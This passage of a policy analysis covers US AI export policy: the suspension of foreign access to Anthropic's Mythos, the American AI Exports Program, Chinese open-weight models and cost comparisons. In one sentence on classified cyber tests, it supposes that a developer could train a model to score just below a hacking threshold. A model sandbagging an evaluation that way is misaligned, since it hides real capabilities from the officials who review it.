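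Allies have a more immediate grievance. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed terms with Anthropic for access to Mythos, as PPC Land reports. Anthropic announced wider access the next day, and on 12 June Lutnick's letter stopped it for everyone. Two weeks later, American institutions were the first to regain access. The Commerce Department can answer that partners abroad carry a higher risk of diversion, and its spokesman pointed to the speed of its response. Fable was also back worldwide within three weeks. But making allied defenders wait makes limited sense as a way to protect American networks, because a flaw in widely used software is just as dangerous in Munich as in Chicago, and an attacker who breaks into a German supplier may be able to reach its American customers. RUSI expects such treatment to push other governments towards open models or models of their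 own.

Keeping the criteria secret is harder to defend than requiring a review. European officials can also demand access to a model, but they do so under a public law, the EU's AI Act. Washington has a good reason to classify its test of hacking ability, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify keeping the rules for choosing partners secret. RUSI asks whether thirty days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period that could be agreed on. The period seems to have been negotiated, since a May draft had allowed ninety days and some in the industry had wanted fourteen, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

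Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. The Center for American Progress worries about political favouritism, such as an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the other. It does not claim that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell under the present arrangement.

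RUSI also fears that the government will gain too much influence over developers, because each one bargains with it alone. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which left the company poorly placed to refuse "voluntary" requests. Developers also have commercial reasons to agree, since good relations with the security agencies can lead to contracts.

### Replacing letters with a law

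Many critics of the June directive still think the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. A reply in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that the episode showed the voluntary approach failing and that the United States needs the kind of standing review body the executive order avoided creating. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic itself supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, provided the procedures are transparent and the decisions have a technical basis.

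Hundreds of millions of people have built deployed AI models into their work. An article in Lawfare argues that when the US government cuts off such a model, foreign customers learn that relying on American AI is risky, even if the suspension is fair and well explained. The best remedy is to make suspensions rare by keeping the model running while its safeguards are repaired, unless the danger is severe.

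Pressure to restrict hosted models may still grow. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials who worry about open models to ask similar questions about closed ones: whether a rival could train its own model on their answers, whether a paying customer will find a jailbreak, and whether someone could steal the weights from a poorly protected data centre. No developer can rule out any of these. Anthropic says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model, so if a single narrow jailbreak justified a suspension, officials could suspend every frontier model on the market.

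## Selling AI abroad as a commercial product

Developers that screen their users still want as many customers as possible, because a frontier model costs a great deal to train but very little to provide to one more customer. Most foreigners who buy access to an American model open an account, pay and start using it without ever dealing with an export official.

### What companies sell

Companies sell AI across borders in four main forms, which place very different demands on the buyer.

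| Product | How the buyer pays | What the buyer needs first | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Monthly fee per person | A phone or computer, and a way to pay | Almost none |
| Developer access to a hosted model | By the amount of text processed | Programmers | Days or weeks of changes and testing |
| Cloud services | By use, often under a long contract | Technical staff, and data that may legally go there | Months or years |
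| Chips and servers | Purchase price | A data centre, power and engineers | Rewritten software and the hardware's remaining value |

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023 at $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is 0.3 per cent of annual income in a country where the average is $80,000, and 24 per cent where it is $1,000. Companies can charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, a little under $5, though even $5 a month would be 6 per cent of income where average income is $1,000. OpenAI also let Indian customers pay through UPI, the country's instant payment system. The payment method matters nearly as much as the price, since many Indians have a bank account but no credit card.

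Programmers building a model into their own software buy developer access, usually called an API. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Models tend to break less common languages into more tokens than English, so the same text costs more to process. Suppose a ministry handles ten million letters a year and pays $10 per million tokens. If each letter takes 500 tokens in English, the bill is $50,000. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the bill is $150,000, and the answers may well be worse because the developer had less text in that language to train on.

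Larger customers often buy models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, together with storage, databases and security. The cloud company serves each part of the world from a "region", a group of data centres in one area. A bank in Ghana can use a region in South Africa or Europe, but only if the law lets its customers' data leave the country. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists data laws among the main obstacles for American companies abroad.

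Those companies had still expanded substantially abroad without the support of a government programme. In 2025, according to IFP, they accounted for more than half the value of investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those data centres.

### Countries the market passes over

Companies do best in countries with many customers who can pay, reliable electricity, fast internet and a language the models handle well. Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore have all of these. A small or poor country may have none of them, and a company that considers only its own profits has little reason to sell there.

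Suppose local sales staff, customer support and legal compliance cost $5 million a year in any country, however small. In a country of one million people, where one person in twenty pays $5 a month, subscriptions bring in $3 million a year. The company would lose money there even if running the model cost nothing. It will probably provide none of these local services and just let people sign up from abroad, if their bank cards are accepted. They can use the model, but nobody has tested it in their language or adapted it for their schools and clinics.

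Electricity is a harder limit for data centres. Microsoft and G42 planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. Kenya's peak demand is roughly two and a half gigawatts, so the finished site could have used about two-fifths as much power as the rest of the country combined. IFP concludes that companies should match projects to real demand and offer smaller ones where appropriate. Many governments have ambitions for AI without knowing what they would use it for, and a company that relies on those ambitions when it builds may end up with an unused data centre.

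Chinese companies also have an opportunity in small markets. They cannot match American chip shipments, but a few Chinese servers sold alongside other equipment may satisfy a country with modest needs.

### Why companies keep models closed

A developer can charge for a model only while customers cannot get the same thing free, so companies that depend on selling their best models usually keep the weights to themselves. The revenue helps pay for the next model, which needs a computing cluster costing billions of dollars. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, describes leading developers' growing financial need to expand into every viable market.

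A hosted model can also save a small buyer money. If the ministry with ten million letters wanted to run Kimi K3 itself, it would need at least 35 H100s to load the model. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $610,000 a year, whether or not they were in use. Sending the letters to a hosted model would cost $50,000 or $150,000, depending on the language. The ministry would also need fewer engineers, and the developer would maintain the model and its safeguards.

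Most of that saving comes from sharing chips with other customers, though, not from keeping the weights secret. Another company can host an open model and spread its costs in the same way. A closed model is therefore worth paying for only if it is better, safer or better supported. American developers can often offer such a model at present. GPPi concedes that American products are superior, while Chinese open models are cheaper to deploy. The case for paying is weaker for a buyer that is large enough to keep its own chips busy, or that fears losing access more than it wants the best model.

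### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad in full-stack packages. The department would choose groups of companies and help them find customers. This is still market diffusion, because officials select which sellers to promote and the companies can sell to any lawful buyer, with or without the government's help.

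The programme started slowly. The order set a ninety-day deadline, and the department announced a launch on the last day, 21 October, as the law firm Baker Botts recounts in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. But companies could not yet apply, and the department first asked for comments. In December, Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, urged it to make clear that the programme would help companies export and not act as a gatekeeper. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout.

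Applications opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. The Department of Commerce received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials had expected far more, as GPPi notes, citing Politico. The department had planned to decide within sixty days of finding an application complete, or by about mid-September for the last ones. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

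These 33 are "pre-set" consortia, which have a standing offer but do not need to have a buyer. American commercial diplomats will present them to foreign governments and companies as a menu. On 30 November the department opened a second phase for "on-demand" consortia, which form around one deal and only have to supply the parts that deal requires.

### What a package contains

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions. This Commerce Department agency, which promotes exports, requires every pre-set consortium to offer five layers:

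- hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services
- systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a particular field, such as health care, farming or government

A buyer can take only some of the layers. The consortium has no minimum number of members, so one large company could in principle cover every layer. The lead company and its ultimate parent must both be American. The consortium must include the largest supplier by value for each layer.

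American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. Officials measure this by where the manufacturing value comes from, which could make the target hard to reach for servers full of chips from Taiwan. They can still approve a package that falls short, and reaching 51 per cent does not guarantee approval.

Models must come from companies at least 51 per cent owned and controlled by Americans. An American company that handles deployment, security and support can also build a package around a foreign open-weight model, unless the model is Chinese. This rules out DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Chinese companies also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

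In exceptional cases, the department lets a foreign "national champion" supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. For example, the French developer Mistral could supply the model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco.

Salesforce, an American business software company, offers one example of a package. According to Stan, the package combines the company's cloud system, which runs on American infrastructure, with data management from Informatica. AI agents run on Salesforce's own models and those of other developers.

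### What designation brings

Designation brings a place on the menu and one or more of three kinds of help. Officials can introduce the companies to foreign governments and argue for them. BIS can prioritise their export licence applications, and other agencies can review their financing requests sooner. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a page for applicants, promises "priority access to federal financing", but the formal notice offers only to pass on referrals with priority. Designation does not guarantee a licence, loan, advocacy or customer, and officials may support a competitor for the same contract.

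Much of the finance would come from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export credit agency. In May, EXIM launched ExportAI, since renamed ExportSI, to offer insurance, direct loans and loan guarantees (EXIM, 2026). Under a guarantee, EXIM repays the lender if the borrower doesn't. Suppose a telephone company in Jakarta borrowed $100 million for servers. If a guarantee cut the interest rate from 11 to 7 per cent, the company would save $4 million in the first year. That saving could easily determine whether it bought American equipment.

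EXIM normally limits its support according to how much of an export comes from the United States. For exports that the Commerce Department has designated, it will also count some foreign content. In EXIM's example, this raises its support for a deal by more than $80 million, or about a third.

Packages are still subject to export controls. Alper and Nellis of Reuters report that sellers of controlled chips would need a Commerce licence before completing a deal financed by EXIM. Designation may shorten the wait for a licence but does not change who needs one. The November chip rule took effect three days after the department named the 33 consortia, and it covers Brazil and Indonesia, two markets that IFP wants the programme to prioritise. Because the rule exempts chips for American companies, a package avoids the new requirement if an American cloud company owns the servers and sells an Indonesian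 ministry a service. Sellers therefore have a reason to offer the cloud service, which leaves the ministry with less control.

### The lock-in argument

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the programme will strengthen American economic and national security and deepen ties with allies (quoted in Department of Commerce, 2026). William Kimmitt, who runs the International Trade Administration, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure around the world to use American technology and follow American standards and values. EXIM wants American AI in use abroad before competitors gain ground.

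Rushing to export AI makes sense only if early sales have lasting effects. CNAS (2025) hopes that early infrastructure and standards will "lock in an enduring advantage" for exporters from the United States and its allies. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, wants Washington to win markets while China is still increasing production. This reasoning holds only if changing suppliers stays expensive for years, the United States gains revenue or influence from customers' reluctance to switch, and Chinese companies are ready to take the customers that American companies don't pursue.

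Some AI products are much harder to switch away from than others. A subscriber can change chatbots in five minutes. A company that uses a hosted model in its software has to rewrite some instructions and test the results. Changing cloud companies is much harder, because the customer has to move its data, replace connected services and retrain its staff. IFP prefers cloud sales to hardware sales partly for this reason. A ministry that buys only servers can run Chinese software on them, but a Chinese competitor to a cloud company must match its hardware, platform and applications together. Lock-in is therefore strongest for cloud companies and weakest for models, where Chinese developers compete most closely.

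Even cloud customers can decide to leave. The French Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical data, had used Microsoft's cloud since 2019. In 2020 the French health minister promised to move it within two years, and it was still there in 2025. Keeping a reluctant customer that long is good business for a supplier, but a strategy meant to shape the world's infrastructure for decades needs customers to stay longer. AI that writes software may also make such moves cheaper.

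Buyers can anticipate lock-in and bargain over it before they sign. If changing suppliers would cost a ministry $5 million, its supplier can raise charges by almost that much over the rest of the contract before leaving becomes worthwhile. A ministry that expects this can demand $5 million off at the start, which offsets the later increases, or a contract that makes leaving cheap, which removes most of the lock-in. Governments that are inexperienced or short of money will get worse terms, so they have reason to take advice before signing.

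Revenue is the easiest benefit to accept, since a cloud customer pays every month. Influence is more doubtful, because Washington can use a customer's dependence only by threatening to withdraw something, and every threat makes other customers more careful. The June suspension of Anthropic's models quickly showed this, although Washington was not trying to bargain with anyone. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision makers. That was too strong, since the department went on to name 33 consortia. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist, thought the suspension might be a one-off, but said companies would need contingency plans in case part of their package became unavailable. The White House defended the suspension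 as a balance between innovation and national security. Foreign buyers have to allow for another such order, because designation does not protect a package from one.

Influence over technical standards needs no threats and may last longer. If hospitals in a country buy American systems, later suppliers will have to make their products compatible with those systems. But GPPi notes that an earlier American campaign to keep Chinese companies out of foreign 5G networks had mixed results, even though telephone networks are much harder to replace than models.

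Whether Chinese companies would fill the gap also depends on the product. Huawei produces only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does, so a country that wants a very large data centre can't simply buy one from China. This limit matters less for small installations. In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek released a free model adapted to Huawei's chips, as Alper and Nellis mention, which makes it easier for Chinese companies to offer a modest package of their own. Chinese models are already available everywhere, regardless of what Americans sell.

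CNAS therefore wants strict controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China to continue alongside the programme, partly so that China has less to export. If those controls work, American sellers of large data centres have more time than talk of a race suggests. The case for hurrying is stronger for small packages in markets that companies, left to themselves, tend to neglect.

### Would companies make these deals anyway?

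A programme that promotes exports does nothing for the lock-in strategy if the customer would have bought American products without it. This is the main complaint of Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, who think the department risks approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The call for proposals favoured markets where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology, but it named no priority countries and left applicants to propose the markets. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, from the newsletter Consensus Drift, expects companies to choose easy markets and officials to favour deals that well-connected people want. Outsiders would struggle to tell when this had happened, because officials judge each package by the "national interest", without a scoring formula.

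Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than thirty countries, so it was evidently able to sell abroad before November. Designation might still help it enter a country where it would otherwise have failed, but its presence on the list is not evidence of that.

Public funding is too small to redirect the whole industry. IFP puts the authorised funds of EXIM and the International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender for projects in developing countries, at about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year for everything they finance, including roads, mines and power stations. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest nearly thirteen times as much, $650 billion, in AI in 2026. A loan guarantee could still matter to a Kenyan company, which borrows on worse terms than Microsoft. IFP would therefore spend the money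 in emerging markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia rather than in the EU or the Gulf, where American companies already have strong partners or a campaign is well under way.

Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that the obvious remedy, supporting only deals that would otherwise fail, could leave the government paying for wasteful projects, because some of those deals would fail for being bad ones. The countries where American and Chinese companies really compete are also the ones most eager to keep both as suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest that officials should seldom start deals themselves. Where a foreign partner has a serious project but faces a diplomatic or regulatory barrier, officials could turn its needs into a clear request, collect American bids and let the partner choose. That would suit the buyer better than a menu of ready-made packages, and competing bids would keep the price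 down.

The on-demand phase partly achieves this, because each application starts from a real opportunity. Winter-Levy and Tawil approve of asking these applicants for a business plan and signs that the buyer is serious. However, the more firmly a buyer has committed, the more likely the deal would have gone ahead without help.

The department could measure some of this. IFP recommends tracking how soon data centres start operating, how fully customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. Those figures would show whether a data centre was little used, but not whether the deal would have happened without government help. To estimate that, the department could compare the later foreign sales of the 33 consortia with those of the other 45 applicants. If officials chose the strongest companies, the comparison would overstate the programme's effect, so a small difference would be fairly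 strong evidence that the programme did little to increase sales.

### What buyers see in it

GPPi gives European governments two readings of the programme. It may be a muddle, with departments that disagree about foreign partners and companies that already had working sales channels. Or it may be an aggressive trade instrument, which Washington could use to make access to restricted chips or models conditional on buying a whole American package. GPPi expects the truth to be a mix of the two. The muddle is better documented so far, and the call for proposals does not require buyers to take all five layers. But the same department licenses the chips and promotes the packages, so European governments cannot rule out the second reading.

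Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, calls the product a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". Buyers usually mean something else by sovereignty. IFP observes that most countries want American technology without depending on it, and suggests data centres inside the customer's borders, hardware that protects data during processing, and tools for testing American models independently. These measures would give a buyer some protection, but would not let it keep using a closed model after the supplier withdrew it.

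European companies may benefit more from the programme than European governments. Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens, SAP and Schneider Electric all showed some interest when the department asked for comments in late 2025, and as members of a consortium they could sell equipment and software in markets where they might not win a contract alone. GPPi advises governments to decide which layers they want to build at home before they respond. A government that promotes Siemens as a supplier to American packages while funding a European alternative will be supporting both the packages and their competitor.

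## Publishing model weights for anyone to use

A government that finds the American packages too expensive, or too easy for Washington to cut off, can download a model and run it. The download is free, but running the model requires paying for chips, and someone had to pay for the training.

### What users can do with the weights

A developer publishes a model by putting its files on a website, usually the American site Hugging Face. Users load the files into a serving program, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Good serving programs are free too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, vLLM, lets the same chips process two to four times as much text without noticeably slower replies.

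Users can also change the model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning and takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A court in Dar es Salaam, for example, could fine-tune it on Swahili judgments. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with fine-tuned versions that other people had made from them. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original on standard tests, and small models gained most. Some of the gain comes from picking the best of hundreds of versions, since a few will score well by luck or because their makers trained them on questions much like those in the test.

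Users can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the memory needed by three-quarters but loses some accuracy. Anyone with enough chips can also run the model as a service and charge for it. Some developers attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama, an early American family of open models, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which affects only a handful of rivals.

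Users cannot tell from the weights what data the developer trained the model on. They can test how the model behaves but cannot rebuild it or check its sources, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than the more common "open-source".

### A large model and a small one

Moonshot published Kimi K3 in a format that stores most of its 2.8 trillion weights in about four bits each. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, gives the total as 1,561 gigabytes, a little over half of what the model would need at one byte per weight. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 743 for the text they are working on. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536, about 25 gigabytes too few to load the model.

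vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for users, also gives eight chips as the minimum, either Nvidia's GB300 or AMD's MI355X or MI350X. A buyer with only H100s needs 32 of them, in four servers.

In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for the eight B300s and $70.40 for the 32 H100s, or about $472,000 and $617,000 a year. These are "spot" prices, for machines that the owner can take back at short notice, and a guaranteed machine usually costs more. These are also the minimum numbers of chips. According to Northflank, a company that helps customers host models, Moonshot recommends at least 64 for a service with real traffic. At the same spot price, 64 B300s would cost $3.8 million a year.

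K3 needs so much memory because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. It has 896 sub-networks but uses only 16 for each token, so each token involves about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. The next token may need different sub-networks, so all of them have to stay in memory. The owner therefore has to pay for enough memory to hold a very large model, even though it does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one, which suits a host with thousands of customers better than an office with fifty people.

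A smaller model is far cheaper. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers Sarvam 30B, which the Indian company Sarvam published in March 2026.

| | Kimi K3 | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 30 billion |
| Memory to hold them | 1,561 GB | About 15 GB at four bits each |
| Smallest practical hardware | 8 B300s | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| Rent for a year | $472,000 for 8 B300s | $19,000 for one H100 |

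The H100 price is one thirty-second of what Spheron charges for its larger cluster, but the small model is less capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Such a buyer would be using roughly last year's AI on a desktop computer.

Importing the B300s may also take an American licence, as it now does for an Indonesian company.

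### Why many users rent

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price for K3's successor as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The ministry in the earlier example handles ten million letters a year. If each letter has 500 tokens and the model writes a 200-token summary, the ministry would pay $10,000 for reading and $20,000 for writing. Renting eight B300s to do the same work would cost almost sixteen times that $30,000 total.

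Most of the difference comes from idle time. If the eight chips can generate 3,000 tokens a second across all their users, they can generate about 95 billion a year. The ministry needs two billion, so it would pay for the other 98 per cent of the capacity without using it. A company that kept the same server busy day and night could produce a million tokens for about $5, while one that used it a tenth of the time would pay $50.

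Yotta Labs (2026), another company that rents out chips, advises most customers to pay for a large model by the token and run smaller ones themselves for frequent, routine work. It sells both services, so it doesn't lose business by giving this advice. Running Sarvam 30B on one H100 for a year costs less than the $30,000 bill for K3.1 Pro, so following the advice would save money here if the small model summarises letters well enough.

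Some buyers will still want to run the large model themselves, for example because the law forbids them to send patient records to another company. Others want to be sure that nobody can switch it off, and part of the $472,000 they spend pays for that protection.

### Openness as Chinese policy

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Chinese policy favoured openness before those models existed. The 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) made open source part of the national digital strategy, encouraging open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets. Jin and colleagues regard this as more than symbolic because five-year plans guide public investment and local governments. The plan preceded ChatGPT and the American chip controls of October 2022, so Beijing did not first turn to openness in response to either.

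By 2025 China had also made openness part of its foreign policy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of that year, available in English in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a transnational open-source community and for help with computing power and data centres, especially for the Global South. The "AI Plus" Opinions, a domestic policy document from the same year, call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Jin and colleagues find three aims across these texts: to draw more developers and companies into China's AI industry, to shape technical standards, and to depend less on foreign technology.

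Several companies have published the weights of their models. Alibaba released more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, kept some models closed before moving towards publishing. The phone maker Xiaomi, the payments company Ant Group and the start-up MiniMax also publish large models.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched K3 and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in the city the next day. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, calls K3's release "seemingly coordinated" with the event.

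Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged countries "to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training averages a modest 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. None of these promises includes chips, although an action plan that Chinese ministries published the same day calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services" (China's State Council, 2026).

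China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among WAICO's founders. Brazil and Indonesia also joined. American exporters want to sell to both countries, which four months later were among the five where BIS introduced its new chip licences. No major Western democracy signed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes WAICO as an organisation for infrastructure and training in the Global South. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees it as a way to steer those countries towards Chinese AI, but notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not done especially well.

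### Token diplomacy

Semafor uses "token diplomacy" to describe China offering developing countries cheap AI in place of the ports, railways and telephone networks of its Belt and Road programme. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives explained to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries how open models could help their economies. The leaders of the big American developers did not attend. Wang Jian, the chief architect of Alibaba's cloud business, told Semafor that AI could be a "resource" for other countries, much as energy is.

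The timing was good because the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models a month earlier, and nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy of Qwen. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's AI diplomacy rests on the combination of near-frontier performance, free weights and low running costs.

A country that accepts free weights still needs chips to run them. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, says China can often supply the infrastructure too, for free or at a much lower price. She calls this "the Huawei strategy", after the company's sales of cheap telephone networks. But China is short of advanced chips at home, so it can do this far more easily for a few ministries than for whole economies. Kyle Chan, a technology analyst quoted in Semafor,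 thinks this diplomacy does not yet "have much substance".

Recipient countries are choosy about whose technology they use. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT Commission, told Semafor that "America leads the pack" and that China was just catching up. Mwasaga is developing a national model that local start-ups can build on with either American or Chinese technology. Cameroon, a founding member of WAICO, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem more comfortable with Chinese models. Some officials worry about these models' undisclosed training data and about answers that follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan, although users can train out some of the slant.

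The State Department warns that China's promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". The warning is fair for a Chinese-built data centre but applies less to a downloaded model, which the user can keep after falling out with China and can replace fairly cheaply.

### Second thoughts in Beijing

Beijing may not always allow overseas access to China's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi praised openness in his speech, then demanded that AI be "secure and controllable". Webster concludes that the leadership has not decided how to balance the two.

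In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. The American order on Anthropic's models made no such exception for hosted use. If officials decided that publishing weights counts as deployment abroad, part of the open route would become security-filtered, but a Chinese developer could still sell foreigners access to its newest model through an API.

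So far the proposal has not stopped the releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the proposal. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models, but Asia Society suspects that the consensus for openness is weaker than they believe.

### American open models

The United States led in open models until about the end of 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came out 71 days after a closed model had first reached its level. By July 2026, the cheap, open U.S. alternatives to Chinese models, such as the 400-billion-weight Trinity Large from the start-up Arcee AI, were less capable than the best Chinese models. Schaefer went further that month, writing of "the absence of cheap, open U.S. alternatives".

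Amazon published a stronger model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion weights, which at four bits each would take up about 550 gigabytes and just fit on a single server with eight H100s. Renting such a server costs about $154,000 a year at Spheron's November rate. For a hospital that already owns one, Ergo may be more useful than a better model that needs four.

American policy favours open models in principle. The AI Action Plan supports them, and the Energy Department has a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research, which Jin and colleagues mention. They also report that Nvidia and other companies have argued that American leadership depends partly on widely used open models. Ergo gives companies in the AI Exports Program an American open model to build packages around. But the government also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on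 the answers of American ones. In a July post that Semafor quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that open source was "not open season on American IP".

### Who pays for free models

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets competitors use its most expensive asset. It has to recoup the development cost some other way, or find a funder who can wait to be repaid.

Moonshot sells access to its models before it publishes the weights. K3 was available only from Moonshot for eleven days, and K3.1 Pro for twelve. The company also offers a version that runs two to three times as fast, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and costs twice as much for most uses, according to Willison. Once the weights are out, any cloud company can sell the same model. If a busy server produces 3,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, a rival could produce a million tokens for about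 $5, compared with Moonshot's $10, and it has no training to pay for. Moonshot can keep customers by being faster, more convenient and first to offer the model, but it cannot charge much more than the rival for long.

Cloud companies have a better reason to publish. When Alibaba gives away Qwen, some of the people who try it rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Models and servers are complements, meaning that a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Semafor reports that Alibaba's cloud business is growing faster than Amazon's, though from a smaller base. Amazon can make the same calculation with Ergo.

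Chips also complement models. Nvidia earns money from any model that runs on its hardware, whoever made it. When Moonshot released K3, AMD had instructions ready for running it on AMD chips. For the same reason, a chipmaker can afford to give away its own models.

State support is harder to quantify. It comes through public investment and local governments, and it seldom pays for a particular model. Investors cover much of the rest. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Z.ai, a leading open developer, had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and lost nearly 3 billion, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing. Those accounts predate its strongest models.

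Some developers already withhold the weights of their best models. In September 2025 Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, only as a hosted service, while still publishing smaller ones. Mark Zuckerberg, who had long argued for open release, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Schaefer expects rising training costs to make closed models more tempting for Chinese companies as well.

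Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, and expects them to do well in repetitive business tasks. If that is right, companies with a cloud or chips to sell will probably keep publishing weights. Start-ups that have only a model to sell are the most likely to stop, and Moonshot, which made the best open model of December 2026, fits that description better than Alibaba or Amazon. An importer would keep every model it had downloaded, but would fall further behind each time a new model was released without its weights.

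### How far open models trail

Raschka measures how many days an open model is behind closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177.

Epoch AI found a wider gap in October. The best open model on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

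| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch's of six or seven seem to differ mostly because they measure different things. When Epoch looked at general ability in May, it found a gap of four months, much closer to Raschka's. Open models are weaker at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

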